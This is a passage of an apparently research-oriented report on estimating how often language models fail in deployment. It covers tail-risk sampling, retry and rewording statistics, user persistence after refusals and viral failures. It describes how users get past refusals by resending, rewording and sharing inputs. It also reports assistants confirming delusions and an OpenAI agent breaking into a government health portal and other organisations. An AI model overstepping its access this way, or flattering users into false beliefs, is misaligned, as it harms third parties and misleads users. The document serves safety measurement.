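Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute, but sampling too few can make models look much safer than they are. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but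 reached 64%, so testing one answer per request did not reveal the difference between the two models.

To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They find the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and partly remove it, which makes an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful answers often enough to study. They then weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

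For example, suppose 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's elicitation probability is then 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version would contain about 100 harmful ones, while 500 answers from the original would probably contain none.

If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few heavily weighted answers can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore adjust how strongly they alter the model, blend its word probabilities with the original's, and can switch to the original after the first few words. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked on harmless but leading questions, where the failure was flattery or invented facts.

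The technique requires access to the model's internals, which developers have but outside testers often don't. It also depends on a grader, which may miss failures. The smallest estimates are the hardest to check. Angell and colleagues compared their results with samples of 10,000 ordinary answers, too few to confirm a probability of one in a billion.

### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues then had another model, xAI's Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. They asked it only for paraphrases, not for versions more likely to succeed, but some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about one in a million when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19%, about 200,000 times higher, when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread".

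That comparison is between the original request and the worst of 25 versions, and picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the difference. Angell and colleagues checked the result by sampling 100 new answers to each version for 100 of the requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. Noise in the original estimates can't explain differences that large.

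An elicitation probability therefore depends on the exact wording of a request. If users chose equally among the 26 versions of the question about xenophobia, Phi-4 would answer harmfully at least 0.7% of the time, even if the other 25 versions never drew a harmful answer. That is thousands of times the rate for the original wording. A test with one wording of each request can seriously underestimate the failure rate in real use, even if no user deliberately looks for a wording that elicits harm.

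Angell and colleagues used the same data to test forecasts for unseen queries. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to an evaluation set and used it to predict how likely the rest were to include a query above a given level of risk. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. A random split like this leaves at least one version of almost every request in the evaluation set, so the unseen queries were mostly new wordings of familiar requests.

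This forecast also uses the observed probabilities directly, so unlike Jones and colleagues' fitted line, it can't predict anything worse than the worst query in the evaluation set. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using importance sampling to get better elicitation probabilities than those for one chosen sentence.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

These forecasts cover only failures the developer has already defined, but a deployment may also produce kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch some of the insects in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species.

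The simplest of these methods is the *Good-Turing estimate*, which divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations, *n*. The result estimates the chance that the next observation will belong to a type not seen before.

Suppose a million conversations contain 40 types of failure, 12 of which occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next conversation contains a new type is then 12 in a million. To see why, imagine removing one of the million conversations at random and treating it as the next to arrive. It would contain a type not found in the others only if it contained one of those 12. The next million conversations should therefore bring at most about 12 new types, and later millions should bring fewer.

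A related formula estimates how many types of failure remain undiscovered. It squares the number of types seen once and divides by double the number seen twice. If 12 types had occurred once and six had occurred twice, the estimate would be 12² ÷ (2 × 6), or 12 undiscovered types.

Böhme demonstrates both estimates with a *fuzzer*, a program that tests software by generating huge numbers of inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing program, the fuzzer had found 447 paths through the code that only one input had taken. The chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The estimate of the number of undiscovered paths was less successful. It was about 1,400 at 12 hours, but the fuzzer found only about 450 more in the rest of the week.

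The fuzzer found no crashes, so an estimate based only on crashes would have been zero, which is far too confident. Böhme therefore also counts harmless behaviour. Any undiscovered bug counts as an undiscovered type, so the chance of finding any new type is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends using this upper limit when a test has found no errors.

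Conversations are harder to count this way because someone has to decide which ones are the same type. A developer who separates mixing bleach with vinegar from mixing bleach with ammonia will find more types that occurred once, and get a higher estimate, than one who groups both as dangerous cleaning advice. The upper limit also fails if the categories do not separate failures from other conversations. For example, a developer who sorts conversations by topic will not count a wrong dose in an ordinary medical conversation as a new type.

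The estimate can be too high when one observation brings several new types at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which a single test run reaches so much new code that the estimated chance of a discovery rises above 10, although no probability can exceed one. The paper corrects this by counting the runs that contain at least one type seen only once, instead of counting the types. If the 12 new types of failure had come from only five conversations, the estimate would fall from 12 to 5 in a million. In tests on real software, this correction reduced the typical error to a fifth of its previous size.

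Adaptive search causes the opposite error, which is more dangerous for anyone relying on a clean record. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and generate variations of them, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises as the search goes on. In 2018, Böhme's preliminary results suggested that the estimates worked reasonably well even for such a fuzzer. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates substantially understated the risk. An engineer who trusted them might stop testing even though reaching the intended level of safety would take orders of magnitude longer. Users who build on each other's successes could bias a deployment record in the same way, so the true chance of a new type of failure might be well above 12 in a million.

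## How far users who retry search for failures

Böhme and colleagues found with fuzzers that forecasts become too optimistic when a search learns from its own results. People who use an assistant can learn from its answers too. Some *resend* a message unchanged and hope for a better answer, some *reword* it, and some *steer* the conversation, one message at a time, towards the answer they want, often without meaning to break the system. How much retrying adds to the effect of volume alone depends on how the chance of failure changes from one try to the next, and on how many people try again.

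### The arithmetic of retries

A user who resends a message in a new conversation gives the model the same input again, so each try has the same elicitation probability *p*, which is the chance of a failure (an answer the developer wanted to prevent). If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 9.6% for 10 tries and 63% for 100 tries.

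In practice, a figure like 1% is usually an average over many requests, and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, warn that the formula need not hold when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose the elicitation probabilities follow the distribution Beta(0.1, 9.9). Its mean is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 9.9), which is still 1%, but the requests are very unequal. About half have less than one chance in 10,000 of producing the failure, while about one in 40 has a chance above 10%. The probability that *K* tries all fail is then a product of *K* factors:

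(9.9/10) × (10.9/11) × (11.9/12) × …

Each factor is the chance that the next try fails, given that all earlier tries failed. The factors rise towards 1 because every failed try is evidence that the request is hard. The first try has a 1% chance of success, but after 10 failed tries the next has only a 0.5% chance, and after 100 it has less than 0.1%. The chance that at least one try succeeds is about 7% in 10 tries and 22% in 100.

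Some requests may never succeed, however often users resend them, for example because a separate filter blocks every message on the topic. Suppose that 80% of requests never succeed and the other 20% succeed on one try in 20. The average success rate per try is again 1%, but no more than 20% of requests can ever succeed.

| Number of tries | Every request has a 1% chance | Chances follow Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 80% never succeed, 20% have a 5% chance |
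|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 20% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 37% | 20% |

The last two columns are hard to tell apart at 100 tries, so a tester who stops there can't say whether the remaining requests are impossible or just very unlikely to succeed. The difference matters a lot to someone whose program can keep retrying all night.

Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. If each rewording draws a new probability from the same Beta distribution, every try has a 1% chance on average, and a user who makes 100 tries succeeds at least once 63% of the time, compared with 22% when repeating a single wording. This holds even if the user learns nothing from the refusals. The success rate for real rewordings probably falls between the two figures, since they keep the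 same topic and some topics are hard in any wording. A user who can tell which wording came closest, and builds on it, may do better than 63%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2, an old model, on 50 harmful requests. It gave no harmful answers on a single try, but within 100 tries of the same wording it gave a harmful answer to half of the requests according to one grader and to all of them according to a cruder one. In the Beta example, after many tries, each further tenfold increase leads about a fifth of the remaining requests to succeed, which is a power law. Researchers disagree about whether real success rates follow a power law, switch to exponential growth after many tries, or do neither, as Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment*.

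That dispute mostly concerns programs that make hundreds or thousands of attempts. For ordinary users, the early part of the curve and the number of people who try more than once matter more.

### What users do after a refusal

Two studies from 2026 examined this question using WildChat, a public collection of 4.8 million conversations from a site that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish what they typed.

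*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) examined 275,635 English prompts that asked for stories. It grouped near-identical prompts into 24,291 families, each of which grew from one original as users changed a character or a plot turn. The models refused about 23% of the sexually explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others.

Of the sensitive prompts that followed a refusal, 17% were resends of the same text within two hours. But people also resend prompts that worked, to get another version of the story, and resends made up 8% of the prompts that followed an answer. About half of the resends after a refusal might therefore have happened anyway. The 17% excludes users who gave up after a refusal, so the share of all refusals that were followed by a resend was lower.

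For the average user, about 36% of resends got past the refusal. Among people who tried both ways, 28% of resends succeeded in a new conversation, compared with 7% in the same one, probably because the same conversation still contains the earlier refusal when the model answers again. However, the model may have been wrong to refuse, so a story that gets past a refusal isn't necessarily a failure.

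Most people did little of this. Half of the families contained three prompts or fewer, but the largest had 1,811. Deshmukh and colleagues identified 2,583 users with at least one family, and most had only one. One user had 5,560 families, 23% of the total, but this "user" may be several people, because the method merged internet addresses that sent near-identical prompts.

Refusals don't explain all of the persistence either. Families of explicit prompts were 1.54 times as large as other families by the same users, even when the models had refused nothing. These users were exploring variations on a theme they liked. In doing so they tested hundreds of similar inputs, as a fuzzer does, though nothing suggests they were looking for errors.

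Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, asked whether a refusal makes people leave. To estimate the effect of the refusal itself, Kireyev compared what users did after models refused or answered nearly identical messages. Comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading, because people who send risky messages tend to leave early whatever answer they get. Kireyev's comparison is possible because the models' answers vary randomly. For example, ten conversations opened with exactly the same request for an invented episode based on the film *Encanto*, and the model refused nine times and complied once.

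With Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, users who were refused were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message, but after adjustment the estimated effect of the refusal was only 3 points.

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models, using WildChat conversations from April 2023 to July 2025 and others from a public demonstration site that ran from April to August 2023. Thirteen combinations of a model and a set of conversations gave precise enough results. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 had the largest drop, at 17 points, and the next two versions had drops of 13 and 10 points.

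Across the 13 sets, users sent another message in the same conversation after 3,046 of about 22,200 refusals, or 14%. Of the follow-up messages that contained text, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request and another 20% escalated with jailbreak-style tactics. Users therefore made a visible retry in the same conversation after roughly one refusal in ten.

Users of GPT-3.5-turbo whose messages carried some sign of risk stood out because a refusal seemed to make them 8 percentage points more likely to send another message, though the margin of error ran from −6 to +22. Of the follow-up messages, 41% were empty and made the model answer again, which often produced what it had just refused. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to about 2 points. The extra messages seem to have come from a minority who kept trying after a refusal.

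The two studies partly correct each other. Kireyev counted a user as gone if the conversation ended, but Deshmukh and colleagues found that 94.2% of edited prompts had their closest earlier version in a different conversation. Some users who seemed to give up had probably opened a new window, where resending works better. But Deshmukh and colleagues grouped prompts by shared wording, so they would miss a user who completely rewrote a request.

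The logs suggest that most users stop after a refusal and a few search hard. The exact shares may not carry over to a mass-market assistant, because both sites attracted enthusiasts and testers, who are probably more persistent than someone who wants a recipe. The logs are also more than a year old, and all the models in Kireyev's study date from April 2025 or earlier. If newer models refuse more consistently, resending a refused prompt will work less often.

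With its own records, a developer can better judge how far users who retry search for failures, provided it links conversations by account. If it treats each conversation separately, it will miss most of the retrying. A record without failures will also look like stronger evidence than it is, because resent prompts are not independent tests.

### Steering without intent

Earlier text in a conversation influences later answers. If one refusal makes another more likely, one agreement may also make another more likely. A user who wants to hear that they are right can then lead the assistant to a false answer without trying to deceive it.

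The largest study of this in real use is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), for example because the assistant confirmed a delusional belief or supplied invented information. That would be about 1,100 conversations in the sample, and 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations.

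Sharma and colleagues also summarised groups of similar conversations in which the potential was moderate or severe. Most commonly, users sought the distortion and built on it, and in most groups the distortion grew stronger as the conversation went on. In one group, users began by suspecting that someone was watching them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, they added relatives, colleagues and intelligence services to the story, while asking questions such as "am I crazy?" The assistant replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users took each reply as proof.

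Users who build on whatever the assistant accepts are doing adversarial search, but these users appear to have been sincere. The study's first screening step removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so deliberate attackers can't explain much of the pattern.

Gradual steering could make a failure that looks negligible in tests of single questions common in long conversations. Suppose the chance of failure is one in 10,000 in each exchange. Over 40 exchanges, the total chance is about 0.4%. If each exchange instead makes failure 10% more likely in the next, the total rises to about 4%, and if the increase is 20%, it rises to about 53%. These growth rates are invented for illustration.

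The Claude study doesn't show that steering causes the failures. Someone with an elaborate belief may write longer and bolder messages whatever the assistant says, and this would still look like escalation. The finding also applies to most groups of conversations, which is a weaker claim than one about most conversations. To separate the causes, researchers need to start conversations with the same question and vary how the user persists.

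*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions and found that they agreed more often with users who stated a wrong opinion over several rounds than with users who stated it once. Objecting without offering an opinion had the weakest effect on two of the models. What users repeat seems to matter more than the fact that they push back.

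Pushing back can also improve an answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models have enough space to reason in their replies, objections lead them to correct more mistakes than they introduce by giving in. A long argument therefore doesn't always make an assistant less reliable.

A chatbot may also stop applying a safeguard if users keep declining the help it suggests. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested chatbots with scripted users who had suicidal thoughts and kept turning down the suggestion to seek help. In 1,852 of 2,550 conversations (73%), the chatbot stopped making the suggestion before the user had declined it ten times. Whether this is a failure depends on what the chatbot said instead, since a good counsellor might also stop repeating the same advice. A test that ended after the first reply would have missed the change.

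Evidence from a care setting also suggests that failures are more common later in conversations. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions between voice assistants and older adults, and found that the assistant drifted from its intended role or procedure in 160 of them. In five of the six types of session, drift was rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle. In one type of memory check, it peaked at 30% when the session was 70–80% complete. Users may have steered the assistant off course, but the later parts of a session may also be harder whatever the user does.

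Developers can't count on users to report failures of this kind. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A person who has spent an hour trying to get the assistant to agree with them is unlikely to complain when it does. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that these failures are absent, and developers need to grade whole conversations, including long ones.

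### How a few probing users can cause most failures

*Probing users* deliberately test a system's limits, out of curiosity, for fun or with bad intent. Even if they are rare, they can account for nearly all the recorded failures.

Let *a* be the share of conversations that come from probing users, *q* the failure rate in those conversations and *p* the failure rate in all the others. The natural failure rate is the weighted average of the two:

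natural failure rate = (1 − *a*)*p* + *aq*

Suppose probing users account for 0.1% of conversations and cause the failure in one of every 10,000 of their conversations, while everyone else encounters it once in a billion. In a billion conversations, a million come from probing users and contain about 100 failures. The other 999 million contain about one. Probing therefore causes about 99% of the failures, and the natural failure rate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the rate for everyone else.

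With these rates, probing users would cause half of the failures even if they accounted for only one conversation in 100,000. The natural failure rate therefore depends heavily on who uses the system. If a company offered the same model to its accountants instead of the general public, and the share of probing conversations fell from 0.1% to one in 100,000, the failure rate would drop about fiftyfold.

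The 0.1% share is an assumption that can be checked only roughly against the logs. In one WildChat sample of general traffic, Kireyev found 540 refusals to risky opening messages among 14,848 conversations with GPT-4o. If one in ten of those refusals led to a visible retry, as in the study as a whole, about 0.4% of conversations would involve one. That figure includes people who only wanted a harmless story and omits people who were probing the model but were never refused. The share could be much lower for an assistant whose users make fewer risky requests.

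A clean record is much weaker evidence about probing users than about users as a whole, as it is for speakers of a smaller language. If only a million of a billion clean conversations came from probing users, the upper bound on their failure rate is 3 in a million. That bound is even weaker if a few heavy users produced most of those million conversations, as they may have, given the uneven activity in WildChat.

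*q* isn't fixed either, because it depends on how good the probing users are at finding failures. They may not find many of them themselves. Deshmukh and colleagues looked for the first jailbreak in each family of story prompts and found that 83.1% appeared in the opening version. Most of these users started with a jailbreak, perhaps copied from someone else, rather than building up to one after a series of refusals, so *q* could rise abruptly if a new working input began to circulate.

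## What sharing and viral attention add

When someone posts an input that makes an AI system fail, other people may send it or variations of it, which changes the inputs the system receives. The public also tends to see the most alarming answers out of millions, which changes people's impression of the system without making it fail more often. A *viral failure* is one whose report spreads so widely that many people see it and some copy the input. It usually involves both copying and selective reporting, which are easy to confuse.

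### Copies and screenshots

Suppose an input normally appears once in a billion messages and produces a failure one time in five. A service that receives a billion messages a day would see this failure about once every five days. Then someone posts the input, and 10,000 people send it the next day, causing about 2,000 failures. The model hasn't changed and the elicitation probability is still one in five, but the natural rate of this failure is 10,000 times as high because the input is 10,000 times as common.

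Ten thousand copies of the same viral prompt let a developer estimate the probability that it causes a failure to within about one percentage point, but they add little evidence about other prompts. If the developer then makes a fix and the next 10,000 copies cause no failures, that shows only that this wording no longer causes the failure.

Copying becomes adversarial search when people vary the input. If 10,000 people copy an input that makes the system fail, and one in ten changes the wording, the service receives about 1,000 variations on it. Because results depend so much on wording, a few variations may work much better than the original, and people will copy those next.

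Sharing also helps users find failures that take more tries than most of them would make alone. The earlier three-feature example takes 3,000 tries, which 1,000 people could manage with three each if they posted their partial successes and built on one another's. The same people working separately would almost certainly find nothing.

People post the strangest answers they get, and others pass on the strangest of those, so the public sees something close to the strangest answer from all conversations. That answer gets stranger as the number of conversations grows. If strangeness followed a bell curve, the strangest of 1,000 answers would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the strangest of a million about 4.9. An assistant could therefore seem to get worse as it became more popular, even if each user was no more likely than before to get a strange answer.

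### Three public failures

In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that soon began sending users racist and sexist replies. Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. The company had an interest in blaming attackers, but if its account is right, sharing mainly helped users search together for ways to make Tay fail. Tay's failure didn't take much volume by later standards, since ChatGPT's consumer users sent 96,000 messages about every three seconds in mid-2025.

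Tay's users may also have changed the system itself. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports Microsoft's statement at the time that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". If Tay learnt from its conversations, people who sent innocent messages could have received answers that hostile users had taught it. The worst tweets alone don't show what share of the 96,000 was offensive, but because the tweets were public, outsiders could have counted the offensive ones, which they can't do with private chats.

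In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of users access to a new chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to it for more than two hours. It told him that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. The newspaper put the story on its front page. In The Ringer's interview *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023), Roose said he had started after seeing screenshots from other people testing the chatbot's limits. In his article, *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, he acknowledged that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot and that most people would probably use it for simpler things, like homework and shopping.

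Screenshots drew more people into probing Bing's chatbot, and then one exceptional conversation shaped what millions of readers thought of it. In the same week, 71% of users gave Bing's AI answers a thumbs-up, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. Microsoft said that the chatbot could go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions, partly because it tended to echo the user's tone, and that most users wouldn't run into the problem.

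Microsoft also revealed how common very long conversations were, which companies rarely do. About 1% had 50 or more messages, according to *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, but the post didn't include how many of those went wrong. The failure rate could be higher than 1%, because 15 questions and their answers make only 30 messages.

The company then limited sessions to five exchanges. This was a sensible quick fix, but a month of perfect behavior afterward would have been little evidence that the model had improved, because users could no longer reach the length at which the trouble had started.

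Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, went viral in May 2024. One recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza, and another drew on satire to answer the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Google wrote in *AI Overviews* that practically no one had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread. Its tests before launch had included red-teaming and samples of typical queries, but the samples could hardly have included the question about rocks. Google had also seen nonsensical new searches that seemed designed to produce errors, which suggests that people were varying the inputs as well as copying them.

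The screenshots were a selection of the oddest answers, and Google said that a very large number of those shared were fake, including ones showing dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. It encouraged anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves.

Rerunning the input shown in a screenshot is a reasonable way to expose a fake, but every check adds another copy of the input to the traffic, and a harmless answer doesn't prove that the screenshot was false. If each attempt has a 5% chance of triggering the failure, ten attempts will all give harmless answers about 60% of the time. Once the developer has removed the failure, even a genuine screenshot can't be reproduced.

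### What a viral report can establish

A genuine viral report shows that a failure can happen. One example refutes a claim that an assistant never gives a certain kind of answer, even if it took the person who posted it a hundred tries. If the input is public and the system hasn't changed, anyone can run the input repeatedly to measure its elicitation probability, which is how often it produces the failure.

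Sometimes a report also helps show why the system failed. Google found very little serious writing on how many rocks to eat, so its system had used a satirical piece republished by a geological software company. Google then made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and better detection of nonsensical queries. A single viral example can therefore lead to a fix that covers many inputs nobody has tried.

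A viral report can't establish a failure rate, because it contains no denominator. The public doesn't know how many conversations took place or what share of the failures people posted. That share depends on the *detection rate*, the share of failures that the developer or the public notices. The expected number of public reports is

reports = *N* × *p* × *d*

where *N* is the number of conversations, *p* is the natural failure rate and *d* is the detection rate in public reporting.

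Suppose that a billion conversations produce 50 genuine screenshots, each showing a different failure. If people post one failure in ten, there were 500 failures, or one in 2 million conversations. If they post one in 10,000, there were 500,000 failures, or one in 2,000 conversations. The same 50 screenshots are consistent with failure rates a thousandfold apart, and knowing the exact number of conversations doesn't narrow that range.

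Google did publish a rate for content policy violations, which it found on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries where an AI Overview appeared. But that figure covers potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so an answer that is merely wrong may not count. On accuracy, Google said only that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that quotes web pages.

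Google's figure counts "unique queries," so a query that produces a violation counts once even if it goes viral and 100,000 people send it. Far more people may then see the bad answer, but the figure won't change. It therefore describes how many different queries produce violations better than how often users see them. It also includes only the violations Google found, and the company didn't explain how it had looked for them.

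### Failures nobody posts

Public attention also has the opposite bias. People post an answer if they recognise it as a failure, find it interesting and don't mind others reading the conversation. A threat from a chatbot meets all three conditions, but a slightly wrong dose for someone's heart medicine may meet none. The table uses invented figures to show how much the failures people share can differ from those that occur.

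| Failure | Times it happens per day | Share that users post | Expected posts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant threatens the user | 10 | 1 in 5 | 2 |
| It recommends mixing bleach with vinegar | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| It gives a slightly wrong dose of a medicine | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |

The wrong dose happens 1,000 times as often as the threat but appears in one-twentieth as many posts. Anyone who ranked the two problems by what they saw online would wrongly conclude that the threat is more common.

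For the same reason, the absence of public reports is weak evidence that failures are rare. The rule of three still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but we have to multiply the number of conversations (*N*) by the detection rate (*d*), so the bound becomes 3/(*Nd*). If people post one in every 100,000 wrong doses, a billion conversations without a public report give the same bound as 10,000 checked conversations without a failure. The failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 wrong doses in the billion conversations.

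A developer can estimate the detection rate by grading a random sample of conversations and checking how many of the failures users had reported. If the sample contained 200 failures and users had reported two of them, the detection rate would be about 1%. The estimate would leave out kinds of failure the grader doesn't recognise.

Even a public report may attract little attention. On 23 November 2022, almost three months before Roose's article, a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic, but they resembled what Roose and others saw later. Microsoft confirmed it had been testing earlier models under that name in India. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping firm Nomic, drew attention to the post only after the new Bing became notorious. He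 said the Microsoft representative who replied to it had no idea what was going on.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That seems too strong, since a tester can also spend two hours provoking a chatbot. If the forum post was genuine, wider use had already exposed the problem, and the company failed to recognise it when told.

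### A breach that took weeks to find

In June 2026 an OpenAI *agent*, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents released in parliament:

- **19 June:** The agent gained access to the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.
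- **12 August:** By this date, almost eight weeks later, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's security staff noticed the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
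- **15 September:** They confirmed that the website had a vulnerability.

Australian government systems also failed to detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

This failure happened during internal training and evaluation, not through ordinary use, as OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) makes clear. The experimental model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products and was not intended for release, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). No log of customers' conversations, however large, would have contained the breach.

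The task closely resembled a natural input, though. OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, one of many questions meant to reflect what users might ask, and the model was supposed to answer from published statistics. The case is therefore good evidence that a harmless question can lead an agent without enough restrictions to break into a website, but it doesn't show how often this happens with the models that customers use.

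The first description of a failure may also be incomplete. OpenAI said in its 10 September email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. IT-Online reports that the company later listed credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. Both times, OpenAI said the model had not accessed individual patients' records.

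OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach because another failure had prompted it to review its earlier training and evaluation runs. In July, its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and expects its review of about 50 petabytes of data to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company disclosed four more incidents in October, including two that it rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened.

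At least part of that autumn's sudden run of disclosures came from a higher detection rate. The Medicare breach, for example, was already three months old when the public heard about it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, describes the change as a sharp rise in misbehavior by agents, but we can't tell from the disclosure dates whether the failure rate had risen as well.

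### Whether crowds produce ever more complex attempts

The value of mass use as a test also depends on whether crowds keep getting better at finding failures. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) argue in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* that the crowds' search has limits, contrary to the view that it is an arms race where every new defence leads to a more sophisticated attack. They collected about 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets, which covered general users, participants at two DEF CON hacker conferences and a site that encouraged people to share their wildest conversations with ChatGPT.

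A program scored each conversation for toxic language. The 36,288 conversations in which both the user's and the assistant's messages were scored as toxic counted as successful jailbreaks, and the 73,941 in which only the user's were counted as failed ones. Creo and colleagues then selected about 104,000 conversations, including normal ones, and compared the users' messages on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was.

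The groups were very similar. Differences were negligible in 33 of 36 comparisons, and the largest difference was in length. User messages averaged 86 words in successful jailbreaks and 46 in normal conversations, but a few very long messages can greatly raise an average. If you picked one message at random from each group, the one from the successful jailbreak would be longer only about 60% of the time. Messages in successful jailbreaks were also slightly more repetitive, which the study counts as less complex.

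Creo and colleagues looked for changes over time using only the WildChat conversations, from April 2023 to May 2024. The complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly level, while the assistant's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to model updates and conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity and that defences can outpace them.

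The study provides good evidence that people who send toxic messages don't usually write anything elaborate, but its labels don't reliably identify deliberate probing. A polite request for dangerous instructions followed by a calm, harmful answer would probably count as a normal conversation, while a user who exchanged insults with the assistant would count as a successful jailbreaker. Creo and colleagues judged conversations by their outcome because intent is hard to measure, but a toxicity score misses many of the outcomes that matter.

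A message's complexity is also a poor guide to how hard it was to find. Assistant B from the earlier example fails after one peculiar phrase, which could be three words long and still take millions of attempts to discover. If users share their results, the logs may contain thousands of copies of a short, simple input and only a few traces of the search that produced it.

The evidence for a ceiling on complexity is even weaker. Creo and colleagues found that none of their measures followed a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are relatively common, and took this as a sign of natural limits. But the exponential and log-normal distributions they tested as alternatives have no upper limit either. Extreme values are just rarer in those distributions, and many people can copy a single extreme success.

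Creo and colleagues also found the largest differences between datasets when comparing the two DEF CON events, held a year apart. They read this as evidence that probing communities do not differ much from the general public. The hackers could also have changed their methods within a year, or the two events may just have set different tasks.

A crowd can send an enormous number of messages and still explore very little, especially when a failure goes viral and people try the same thing. People mostly look for failures that interest them, and once they have an input that works, many copy it instead of looking for another. On WildChat, for example, many people who wrote story prompts tried only a few variations.

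Creo and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe only what users had tried so far. They warn that researchers might develop more sophisticated inputs, which ordinary people could then copy. Because copying takes no skill, the average user's ability to find such inputs would matter little once someone more capable had published one that worked.

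## Whether ordinary traffic or selected hard prompts predict failures better

A developer preparing a new model can test it on a random sample of past conversations or on prompts that made earlier models fail. The random sample resembles what users will send, but most of it is harmless. The hard prompts produce plenty of failures, but they don't show how often users will run into one.

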